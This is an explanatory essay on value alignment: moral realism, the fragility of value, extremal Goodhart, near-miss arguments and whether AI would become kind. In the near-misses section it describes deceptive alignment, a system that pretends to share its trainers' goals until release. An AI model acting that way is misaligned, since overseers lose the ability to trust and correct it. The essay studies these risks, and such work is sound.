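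The model also assumes that the AI has values, because without them nobody would be there to give the AI's world its score of 1. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) asks what it would take for an AI to value anything. It argues that the rise of advanced AI that doesn't genuinely feel or value anything would be a disaster for life, one that even committed transhumanists could not accept calmly.

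### Street's dilemma

We could avoid this difficulty by judging both worlds by a standard that did not depend on any species' preferences. Moral realists think such a standard exists. They hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them, so a species could approve of its own cruelty and be wrong. Anti-realists deny this, and those relevant here hold that value depends in some way on the attitudes of creatures who value things.

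The philosopher Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that realism about value fits badly with evolution. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A realist has to explain how that influence relates to truths about value that hold independently of what people value, and Street thinks both possible answers fail.

One answer is that natural selection's influence on human values had no relation to what is truly valuable. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led humans to the right values, as if an unsteered boat had drifted to Bermuda. A realist who gives this answer should conclude that human values are probably far from correct.

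The other answer, which philosophers call a tracking account, is that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value. It competes with a simpler explanation, which Street calls the adaptive link account. On the tracking account, our ancestors believed that parents ought to look after their children because this was true and seeing that truth helped them to reproduce. On the adaptive link account, parents who felt that way looked after their children, and the children survived. Street rejects the tracking account on scientific grounds, because the second explanation works equally well whether or not the belief is true.

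Street's argument implies that either realism is false or people know very little about what is good. She accepts that realism is false, and explains that for an anti-realist, the truth about value doesn't conflict with the many nonrational causes of our values, because that truth depends on our values.

Some realists defend tracking. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, replies to the three main objections and concludes that a link between moral attitudes and moral facts is less implausible than most philosophers have assumed. *Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* examines a defence based on simplicity. Nearly everyone accepts a tracking account of at least some attitudes about evidence and belief, since ancestors who reasoned badly about predators left fewer descendants. A realist can use the same account for morality, while some anti-realists need a separate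 one. Those anti-realists do without independent moral facts, but they have to explain why that matters more than having a single explanation. The comparison with predators seems weak, however, because a false belief about a leopard could get someone killed, and it is much less clear how a false belief about justice would have done so if it led to the same behaviour as a true one.

Other realists, including David Enoch, look for a third factor that connects selection with value, so that neither has to cause the other. Creatures that want to survive leave more young, so selection favors that desire. If survival is generally good, their desires roughly match what is good without anyone having tracked a moral truth. The weakness of this reply is that it assumes survival is good, which selection would have led us to believe whether or not it was true.

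*Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which defends Street, also singles out two objections to the implications of her argument as the most compelling. Katia Vavova argues that the reasoning would undermine all our beliefs, not only the moral ones. Derek Parfit attacks constructivism, the form of anti-realism that Street prefers, on which the moral facts depend on what people's actual values would become after a certain procedure of reflection. A constructivist may have to say that a perfectly consistent torturer, whose values would survive any amount of reflection, makes no mistake. That is hard to accept, and especially awkward for anyone hoping to show that an AI with terrible values would be wrong to act on them.

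### The parity argument under each view

Under realism, the illustration includes a third unit vector, t, for the independent standard. The true value of a world x is then t · x. Humans still rate their own world 1, but its true value is w1 · t, which might be anything from −1 to 1.

If neither selection nor training had any relation to t, then human values and the AI's values both point in random directions relative to t. Each world then has an expected true value of 0, with a spread of 0.1 for 100 features. This puts the two cases on a par, but the parity argument also includes the claim that human values made a good world, and on this version of realism nobody has grounds for that claim.

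A realist who thinks that human values do point towards the truth gets a different result. Suppose that w1 · t and w2 · t are both 0.7, and that the rest of each vector is random. Humans and the AI would then share 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the ratings would come out roughly like this:

| Judge | Human world | AI world |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 0.49 |
| The AI | 0.49 | 1 |
| Independent standard | 0.7 | 0.7 |

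Humans would consider the AI's world about half as good as their own even though the two were equally good. So a realist has some reason not to trust her first reaction to a strange future. But the AI's 0.7 in the table is an assumption. For that to hold, whatever connected human values with moral truth would have to operate in training too. If our ancestors tracked moral truths because doing so helped them survive, we need an explanation of why tracking them would help a network score well. If selection made people value survival and survival happens to be good, then training would have to push the AI towards something that also happens to be good. A very intelligent AI might discover moral truths by reasoning, but it would not necessarily want to act on them.

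Under anti-realism, the last row of the table no longer applies. The claim that human values made a good world then means that the world is good by human standards. That is easy to defend, but any species that got its way could say the same of its own world. The claim therefore no longer helps show that humans should be content with an AI's values. An AI's approval of its own world gives humans no reason to want that world unless they already care whether the AI gets what it wants.

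Some people also take anti-realism to favour parity because, if no standpoint is correct, preferring the human one is mere prejudice. But neutrality between standpoints is itself something that certain creatures value, and a mind with no values would not demand it. People who value neutrality can count the AI's satisfaction in favour of the AI's world, as part of their own w1, but anti-realism gives no grounds for saying that people who don't value it are mistaken. Either way, the answer depends on how much the two sets of values overlap. Anti-realism therefore removes the parity side's best evidence without proving the pessimists right, because humans would still have reason to welcome the future if the overlap were large.

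### Choosing values for an AI

Developers have to choose what to aim for before philosophers have settled any of this. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for that choice. These arguments hold that moral beliefs lose support if selection would have produced them whether or not they were true. In an example Dale and Saad adapt, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there, but you no longer have good grounds for it.

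Dale and Saad then imagine an engineer choosing values for an AI. Her values are correct, but she has misleading evidence that a debunking argument defeats them all. They think she should not simply build them in. She might prefer to have the AI follow whatever moral theory is true. But her belief that this is the right aim is also a moral judgement, so the same argument would defeat it.

Dale and Saad think arguments against moral beliefs are least plausible when they target all such beliefs at once. Narrower arguments are harder to dismiss. Suppose a bias against digital minds leads people to ignore those minds' preferences when deciding what AI should do. If the bias comes from the kinds of cooperation that were open to our ancestors, and not from any insight into what digital minds lack, the case for ignoring those preferences fails. The AI's view of its own world would then have to carry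 some weight alongside human views.

Choosing human preferences as the target does not avoid the problem. They include those of sadists, and people may want an AI to take account of the best evidence, including evidence about where their values came from. Anti-realism only partly avoids the problem. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. On a constructivist view, the belief is true only if it would survive fully informed reflection. If it would not survive because of facts about its evolutionary origin, those facts are evidence against the belief.

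A capable AI could also work through these arguments itself. If it first encountered them after its release, its values might shift unexpectedly. Training it to accept only the sound ones is also risky. An AI that learned to reject favouritism towards our own species as a product of tribal feeling might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family.

For this reason Dale and Saad would rather have an AI change its values too little than too much. An AI that wrongly ignores a debunking argument keeps a human mistake, which people may be able to correct later, but one that wrongly accepts such an argument could become dangerous even if it had been safe before. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, and letting it act only when its members largely agree. In their example, three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, who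 judges acts by their overall consequences, a deontologist, who believes in duties that hold whatever the consequences, and a defender of common-sense morality. The tester gives them invented evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad, then has them vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The models don't know that the person is imaginary. If the rule requires consensus, a single vote against stops the killing.

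The safeguard fails if every member falls for the same argument, and three copies of one model may be more alike than their roles suggest. Cautiously keeping human preferences is also risky. Dale and Saad note that, given humanity's moral record, an AI aligned with those preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. If keeping them is a mistake, it is the safer one only while someone is still able and willing to correct it.

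## How much is lost when values differ slightly

In the vector model, people rate a world built on slightly different values almost as highly as one built on their own. Yudkowsky thinks they would find such a world nearly worthless. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals. Writers on AI now use "fragility of value" for the somewhat broader claim that a future shaped by values slightly different from ours would lose most of its worth to us.

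Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he can't imagine and whose lives he could never understand, and he thinks a good outcome looks like that. But he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if something wants it and works for it, and a paperclip maximizer would not.

Yudkowsky's main examples are minds that have almost all human values but lack one part. A mind without boredom finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. A mind that wants human feelings, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, feels that it has made a discovery, found a perfect lover or helped a friend without doing any of these things. A mind that places no value on experience makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, but not every one.

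Yudkowsky argues that a mind can be clever without getting bored. Exploring is useful for almost any goal, he says, but only up to a point. Someone who wants the best soup in town might try twenty restaurants and then go to the best one every night. Yudkowsky expects most possible minds to behave like this, and considers the human wish for novelty for its own sake a peculiarity of our evolution.

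Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. It argues that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value, but that if an alien species had evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a good future requires AI to inherit human values in detail. If a few broad qualities are enough for friendship, a mind could differ from us in many details and still make a future worth having. Most small differences would then do little harm, and the danger would come from losing one of the few essential qualities.

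### Adding and multiplying

How much a missing part matters depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a future's worth has ten parts, such as happiness, freedom, friendship and variety, each scored from 0 to 1. If worth is their average, a future that scores 0.9 on all ten is worth 0.9. If worth is their product, the same future is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

| Scores on the ten components | Worth if they add up | Worth if they multiply |
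|---|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Yudkowsky's examples belong in the bottom row, and he judges them by the right-hand column. Someone who adds values together would instead say that a universe replaying one blissful moment forever has lost variety but kept the bliss.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, suggest that multiplication may fit many moral views. They compare the future to a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. They think this person's wellbeing may be much closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, but it is a milder result than the bottom row of the table. Severe depression can make a life much worse without making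 its friendships and work worthless, so the truth may lie between the two columns.

In one toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent of them scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures score even half of that.

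Nothing in the model refers to AI. Humans would also need high scores on all five factors, and the model contains no reason to think they would get them.

### Small errors under extreme optimization

Soares's point that goals which agree in ordinary cases can favour very different extremes is called extremal Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

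For example, an AI divides 100 units of resources between comfort (c) and novelty (n). People rate the result as √(c × n), so neither is worth anything without the other. The AI has learned a slightly different rule, 0.51c + 0.49n.

| Comfort / novelty | AI's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 | 49.8 | 49.0 |
| 50 / 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 60 / 40 | 50.2 | 49.0 |
| 100 / 0 | 51.0 | 0 |

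The ratings in the first three rows differ by at most 1.2, so a developer who tested the AI on such cases would probably be satisfied. If the AI can only choose splits between 40/60 and 60/40, it picks 60/40, and people lose 2 percent of what they could have had. If it can choose any split, it picks 100/0, gaining 0.8 points on its own scale while people lose everything.

A short proof shows what has to go wrong for this to happen. Let V be the human rating and U the AI's, and suppose they never differ by more than ε in any world the AI could bring about. Let h be the world people like best and a the world the AI likes best. Then:

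V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(h) − ε ≥ V(h) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the AI rates *a* at least as high as *h*. People therefore lose at most 2ε, however powerfully the AI optimizes. Between 40/60 and 60/40, ε is about 1.2, so the limit is 2.4, and the actual loss is 1. Over the full range, the ratings differ by as much as 51, so the limit rises to 102, which is too high to rule out a large loss. An error can't ruin the future if it stays small in every world the AI can reach. Fragility requires an error that is small in the situations people have checked but large in some other situation the AI can reach.

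Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes a more general version of this argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Within a small range of options, the ones that score well by a slightly wrong goal usually score well by the right one too. In a much larger range, this correlation may disappear, so that we can't infer anything about a world's value by the right goal from the fact that it is the best possible by the wrong one. The best guess is then that it is as valuable as a random world. Yudkowsky finds a random arrangement of matter boring, so he would expect to be disappointed. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation disappears.

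The comfort example doesn't supply that explanation either. Its result depends on the AI treating comfort and novelty as interchangeable when people do not. Suppose the AI had instead learned c^0.6 × n^0.4, which gives comfort too much weight but, like human values, still requires some of both. It would choose a 60/40 split even if every split were available, and people would get 98 percent of the best result.

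### Missing parts and blurred ones

Grace objects that a real AI is unlikely to make the errors in the standard examples, which leave something out altogether, such as boredom or consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. People can make that mistake when they list features by hand, but a system that has learned from many pictures of faces produces something close to a face. Grace expects an AI's picture of human flourishing, if learned from examples, to be wrong in a similarly blurry way. She thinks the future it created would probably be much better than one based on a philosopher's hand-written list, though still short of ideal.

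Even a written list of human values might capture more of what we want than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. His examples are minds missing one part of human values, which is the sort of mistake a writer might imagine in an hour. A hundred people who spent a hundred years describing what they wanted might get quite close, though Grace says she has no good sense of how close.

One reply is that producing a typical face is easier than finding the most face-like thing possible. A generator that imitates photographs produces images similar to them, but an optimizer that searches for the highest score from a face detector may produce something very different. Image classifiers have labeled images that look like static to people with near-certain confidence. So the comparison with faces supports Grace's argument if the AI does the kind of thing it has seen good people do, but much less if it searches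 every possible world for the one its learned standard rates highest.

Another reply is that anyone who claims slight errors in values are harmless, or that they are fatal, has to say how they are measuring the size of an error. Two goals that sound almost the same to a person, such as "people are happy" and "people look happy", may be far apart in the way a network represents them. A small change inside the network may also make a large change in its goals.

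Grace's second objection is that the argument usually assumes an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its first values forever. If AI spreads through the economy gradually, people may be able to correct it as they go. The outcome would then depend on whether they can correct its values faster than it gains influence. The world already contains many agents with somewhat wrong values, including companies, political parties and individuals, and laws and social pressure keep most of them from doing too much damage. Grace finds the present situation fairly alarming too, but it isn't obvious to her that slightly misaligned AI would be worse. By the time people could no longer correct it, its values might be good enough for a wonderful future, even if not the best possible one.

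A commenter responded that today's agents do limited harm mainly because none is much stronger than the rest. For example, no government has eliminated dissent, and no army has stopped terrorism. An AI more powerful than most other agents combined would not face the same limits, even if it had become that powerful slowly. This is a good objection to relying on laws and social pressure, but it doesn't affect Grace's point about blurred values, because a very powerful AI with the c^0.6 × n^0.4 rule would still give people most of what they wanted.

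### Futures run by other people

Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to AI. It sets no minimum for how much values must differ, and people's values differ too. Several of his friends would approve of a universe that repeated the best experience forever, or of people living happily inside experience machines. If Yudkowsky is right that these futures are worthless, the friends are in effect paperclip maximizers relative to him.

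Classical and negative utilitarians are even more alike. They have the same kinds of bodies and brains, and often read the same blogs. But classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Carlsmith says that with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would want it empty. Even classical utilitarians might disagree with each other about exactly which state of mind is the most pleasant. And if Bob and Sally are complete egoists, they want different outcomes because each wants everything for themselves.

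Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander to explain how people can agree now and disagree so badly later. On the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, it doesn't matter which line you take from Balboa Park to West Oakland. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, in the opposite direction. Similarly, moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because people judged the theories by familiar cases like these. The theories disagree when someone follows them to their extreme conclusions.

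Carlsmith also applies the argument to a single person over time. If tiny differences in values are enough to ruin the future, you can't trust the person you will be after you read a book or fall in love. The only safe ruler of the universe would be you as you are now. He does not attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky and expects most people to find it unappealing, but he uses it to show where the assumptions lead unless something limits them.

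Less may be lost between humans, because they share genes, bodies and ways of growing up, and perhaps they would agree about what matters if they thought about it for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt it. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction puts them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people may agree now only because they haven't reflected enough to diverge. Much of their agreement also concerns things like health and money, which are useful for almost any purpose, so it is weak evidence of what people would do once they had plenty of both.

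Yudkowsky gives a pessimist's reason to expect an AI's goals to drift. Reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to false predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal. An AI that reflects on a messy set of desires could settle on any of many consistent versions. Carlsmith replies that human desires are messy too and that reality doesn't correct them either. He accepts that people and AI start from different places, "worryingly much" so, and that this matters. But the argument then depends on how large that starting difference is, which the claim that small differences are fatal does not establish.

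A pessimist could accept that most people would also make a terrible future if they had total control. That is consistent, but it turns the argument into a reason to fear anyone with that much power, and the human-led future is then better only if it avoids giving such power to one person or group. Carlsmith thinks very many people would make a far better future than one full of paperclips, even as all-powerful rulers. If he is right, values can differ to some degree and do only moderate damage, and an AI's values might differ from ours by no more than that.

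Carlsmith suspects that much of the problem comes from imagining a dictator. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because none of them can rearrange everything. A commenter under his essay adds that if every powerful agent with different values made the world worse for us, ordinary population growth would too, but doubts that a selfish person would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion. Carlsmith doesn't think a balance of power is enough, though. A world of rival AIs that want staples, thumbtacks and paperclips may be better than a world with only one of them, but perhaps not by much, and humans might have nothing to offer in a bargain. He thinks some of the power has to belong to agents who care about good things.

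### Near misses

Udell's post, *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, is about whether an AI's values would end up only slightly wrong, whereas the disagreement so far is about how much would be lost if they did. He could see why most errors might produce a worthless future, but wondered what rules out an AI that misses some of what people care about and keeps the rest.

Udell argues that training, like natural selection, keeps the first goal it finds that works reasonably well. Simple goals are easier to find, and near-human ones are complicated. He says that even near misses take up an "impossibly tiny" part of a space of models weighted by simplicity. He compares hoping for a near miss to hoping that puddles on a countertop will turn back into ice cubes.

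The premise about complicated goals is called *complexity of value*. The entry of that name explains it with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies something. On this view, any program that fully specifies what we want AI to want would be long. Yudkowsky has used the example of a 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) exact description of worthwhile happiness. Under a common simplicity weighting, each extra bit halves a goal's weight, so this description would get a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, a decimal with more than 2,400 zeros after the point. Slightly altered versions would be about as long, so they would have tiny weights too.

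One commenter objected that real machine learning systems do not weight goals this way. Goals that a system forms early in training may influence what it learns later, so the outcome depends partly on the order in which goals appear, not only on how simple they are.

Another commenter compared aiming an AI at human values to sending a rover to Mars. Nearly all of space is far from Mars, but a spacecraft that misses Mars has a good chance of missing narrowly, because engineers aimed it there. If people make a fairly small mistake in aiming an AI at human values, its values could likewise end up close to ours.

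The reply in the thread raised deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its trainers' goals. Such a system would be like a spacecraft that looks aimed at Mars until its release, when it could go anywhere. The defender of the comparison answered that deceptive alignment would be more like crashing on the launchpad. The defender added that developers will probably use some technique against deception, and that training may give a system roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to deceive anyone.

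Both sides can be partly right, because a goal's performance in training counts as well as its simplicity. Suppose the right goal always gives the right answer, while a wrong goal has an even chance of doing so in each of 8,000 independent cases. The chance that the wrong goal gets them all right is 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, which cancels the whole advantage that simplicity gave it. Real training cases are not independent, so many more might be needed, but the number of simple goals in the abstract is a poor guide to which goals training will produce.

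This calculation does not apply to a deceptive system, which can give the right answer every time, whatever its goal. Nor does it apply to a system whose goal happens to match the right one throughout training, such as one that wants red things and is trained in a maze where every door is red. Common deception would therefore strengthen Udell's argument and weaken the comparison with Mars. The *complexity of value* entry also limits its claim to solutions that are not "meta". A meta solution, such as an instruction to find out what people want and do it, might be short, especially for a system that has already learned about people from their writing.

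Even without deception, the comparison with Mars is only somewhat reassuring, because a craft that misses the planet by a hundred miles has still not landed. How much is lost when an AI narrowly misses human values again depends on which part of them it misses.

### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many futures would be very good even if humanity survives. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. With extinction set at zero, a eutopia has at least 90 percent of the best feasible future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 percent. They define these percentages by preferences between gambles. If you prefer an even chance of eutopia or extinction to the certainty of some other future, you value eutopia more than twice as much as that future.

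Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They think this world could still fall far short of the best feasible future. It might be far too small, or treat digital minds as property. Its people might also be wrong about what wellbeing is. If only conscious experience matters, people who spend their lives on friendship and achievement are wasting resources that could support blissful machines. But filling the universe with such machines would lose nearly all the possible value if friendship and achievement matter in themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which view is right, and they think there is often no option that would be safe on every reasonable view.

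"No Easy Eutopia" calls a moral view "fussy" if it counts very few futures as mostly great, and "easygoing" if it counts many. On the simplest fussy view, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. Humanity might be able to reach 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would get one 20-billionth of the possible value. For a future to be mostly great, the resources would also have to go to almost exactly the right use, because the best uses are probably far better than typical ones.

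A view on which value has an upper limit may not avoid this. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to it. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends heavily on how the view counts bad things. Suppose it limits good and bad separately, treats them symmetrically, and counts a common-sense utopia in one star system as halfway to the upper limit. A civilisation spread across billions of stars could then fall below the mostly-great line because of a single star system's worth of suffering.

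The easygoing alternative subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this also has strange results. A million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally bad things would cancel out, and adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the whole future mostly great. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that a fussy view isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that people should prefer a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that sound wonderful, such as a common-sense utopia. Anyone who would rather have the common-sense utopia than take that gamble values it at least 60 percent as much as eutopia, which makes it mostly great. They treat this preference as an intuition that better theories may overturn,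 but it could equally be evidence against those theories.

Their result also differs from Yudkowsky's on how bad a future that misses the target would be. A common-sense utopia may have a tiny fraction of the best feasible value and still be wonderful for everyone in it, whereas Yudkowsky expects a future that people would find pointless. The post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* suggests that huge resources could even make the target easier to hit. If only a few human values take ever more resources to satisfy, an AI with just those few could give us almost everything we want, but the post leaves open whether human values are like this.

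People may be able to reach a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers tried to build them. People might similarly reach a mostly-great future by agreeing on what is good, or by bargaining so that those with different moral views each get most of what they want. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10 percent. If a human-led future would achieve only that much, an AI with slightly wrong values could miss nine tenths of the best possible value and still do about as well.

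## Whether kindness would arise a second time

In the vector model, two species rate each other's worlds highly only if their values have enough in common. Concern for others would be the most useful value to share, because a species that has it might make a world where others could live well too. Humans have some of this concern. An AI with unintended values could easily turn out kind if most processes that produce intelligent minds also produce kindness, but there is much less reason to expect that if human kindness depended on a string of accidents.

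### How selection can favour kindness

An animal that gives away food has less for itself, so one might expect selection to remove generosity. In the 1960s the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping spreads anyway:

rB > C

C is how many young the helper loses by helping, and B is how many the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Suppose an animal that shares food has 0.3 fewer young and the recipient has 0.8 more. Between full siblings, rB is 0.4, which exceeds C, so a gene for sharing spreads. Between half-siblings, rB is only 0.2, so the gene dies out.

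Most animals can't measure relatedness, so they rely on cues. Suppose the gene makes its carriers share with anyone who grew up in the same nest, and one nestmate in ten is unrelated while the rest are full siblings. The average r falls to 0.45 and rB to 0.36, so the gene still spreads. It would stop spreading only if at least a quarter of nestmates were unrelated. Selection for helping relatives can therefore produce real affection for unrelated animals, as long as the cue is right often enough.

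Helping can also pay between unrelated animals if they keep meeting. Robert Trivers developed this idea, reciprocal altruism, in the 1970s. Say that each of two neighbours can help the other at a cost of c, that the help is worth b, and that after each exchange there is a chance w of another. Two neighbours who always help each other can each expect (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A neighbour who accepts help once and gives none gets b, and then nothing more. Helping is the better policy when

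(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to wb > c.

If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 3, the chance of meeting again has to be above one third for the rule to favour helping. That chance is close to 1 in a band of a few dozen people who will know one another for decades, and close to 0 with a traveller passing through. The rule also doesn't favour helping somebody who will always be nearby but can never reciprocate, because the gain in wb comes from the help given in return.

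Hamilton's and Trivers's rules describe when helpful behaviour spreads. A creature could in principle follow both by cold calculation, but humans evolved affection, gratitude and guilt instead. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares guess at the origin of another ingredient, empathy. Our ancestors needed to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ape had a brain very like the ones it was trying to predict. It could use its own as a template by taking on another ape's wants and beliefs and noticing what thoughts followed. The ape's own feelings were never fully separate from the ones it imagined, which is why people wince when a rock lands on somebody else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that selection later reused the same machinery to let apes think about themselves. They expect the true history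 to be more complicated, with roots that may be much older than primates.

### Concern for strangers

People in London came to object to the enslavement of people they would never meet, which kinship, reciprocity and wincing at others' pain don't explain. Yudkowsky and Soares give much of the credit to culture, and to Christianity in particular. Christians believed that God had made all human beings and that everyone therefore had equal standing in heaven. This belief helped the religion spread, because it obliged Christians to send missionaries abroad, and it later played a part in ending most slavery. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think humanity would have reached the same conclusion without such a specific religious idea, but they doubt it. They add that nobody yet knows whether a society can keep its universal concern for a century or two after losing a religion that supports it.

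Christians owned slaves for most of the religion's existence, so a belief in equal souls was not enough to end slavery. Christianity was also not the only source of universal concern. In China, Mozi taught impartial care for everyone some four centuries before Christianity, and Buddhists extended compassion to all creatures that can suffer. Humans seem to have several routes to the idea, but all of them started from a human brain, so having several is only weak evidence about what other minds would arrive at.

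Caring about strangers also doesn't guarantee treating them well. Missionaries who cared about the souls of distant people sometimes converted them by force. Over the centuries people have become better at caring for one another, partly because the people being cared for complained and had enough power to be taken seriously. An AI far stronger than everyone it cared about might never be corrected in this way.

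In *The Kindness Paradox*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams says that humans are born with brain areas for caring and others for hatred and aggression, and that circumstances activate one or the other. He thinks humans are capable of far greater kindness than any other animal, and of far greater evil. If the process that made us kind ran again, how much of each it would produce would be uncertain.

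### The case for an accident

Soares wrote *Niceness is unnatural* to answer people who hope that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, will become compassionate in roughly the way humans did. These people point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population. They argue that humans are good at spotting partners who don't really care about them, so those who do care have an advantage.

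Soares replies that kindness was useful to our ancestors, presumably because it made alliances easier to form, and that other traits can serve the same purpose. A long record of honesty also wins allies, as does a mind that others can inspect. Some kinds of mind might even merge with a potential ally.

Even a creature that takes on some of its allies' goals must settle how much of those goals to adopt, how long to stay patient and which kinds of cheating to watch for. Humans settled these matters under the pressures of their own past. A very different mind would probably settle them differently, and people might not recognise the result as kindness. Soares gives the example of corruption by power. People know roughly how power corrupts humans and can guard against it, but an AI might be corrupted by some other kind of power that nobody thought to withhold.

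In his account of empathy, natural selection could use an ape's own brain as a template for modeling other apes because their brains were alike. Gradient descent can't do the same, because a new network doesn't begin with a humanlike brain that training could reuse. The network has to learn about humans from scratch, as something unlike itself. In the example on If Anyone Builds It, an AI can't discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, since it has no toes and no nerves that signal pain. By analogy, someone who had only seen living arms might expect a robot arm to need blood, though the good reasons for blood in living arms concern what evolution could easily build.

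Soares also worries about how an AI might resolve conflicts among its own motives. An AI might be kind to people it can see through its camera and indifferent to everyone else. It could remove the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by ceasing to care about the people it sees. Humans face similar choices. A man who loves mocking his opponents may have a faint doubt about it, think it over and stop, even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. Soares calls his specific examples implausible and uses them only to show that a small difference in how a mind reflects can make a large difference in how it ends up. The man's case is encouraging in one way, since reflection made him kinder, but he is human and already had the doubt when he began to reflect.

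Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure how common kindness is even among evolved aliens. Perhaps some species became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, and evolved an exact sense of how much ancestry they share with another individual, such as 50 percent or 12.5 percent. In the nest example, such creatures would feed their siblings and let the stranger starve. Others might resemble ants, whose workers are so closely related that a colony can hold together without any general friendliness. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders. They have no sample of aliens to estimate that figure from, and use it to express how little they trust the human example. They think an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text is much less likely to care than an alien species is.

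A list of accidents can make an outcome seem rarer than it is. Suppose that the human route to universal kindness needed ten conditions, each with an even chance of being met. The chance of meeting all ten is 1 in 1,024. But if there were a hundred independent routes to some kind of concern for outsiders, each just as unlikely, the chance that at least one worked would be about 9 percent. The contingency argument shows that the human route was unlikely to be repeated. It shows that kindness is rare only if there are few other routes, or if the other routes lead to outcomes humans would not like. Soares believes they lead to such outcomes, citing the many details that a different mind could fill in differently.

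### Does empathy come free?

One proposed route to kindness would be open to many kinds of learning system. In 2023 the researcher Beren Millidge argued that brains like ours produce a basic form of empathy by default, before selection encourages it. A brain can't test how rewarding every situation is, so it learns a general model that estimates reward from a description of the situation. "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" have similar descriptions. If the first is rewarding, the model will predict some reward for the second as well, and the person will enjoy seeing someone else hugged. On this account, selection often reduces empathy, for instance by excluding rivals from it.

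*Against empathy-by-default* argues that good feelings about one's own rewards would not keep spilling over to other people's. It is a reply by Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains produce social instincts in the hope of making AI safer. He compares tofu with feta. They look alike, so a child who likes tofu may have a good feeling about feta on first seeing it, but after one bite the child has a separate opinion of feta. "Me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" differ far more, since only the first fills my stomach, and a reward model would soon learn the difference. If the spillover began at 0.8 of the original reward and each disappointment halved it, five disappointments would leave 0.025.

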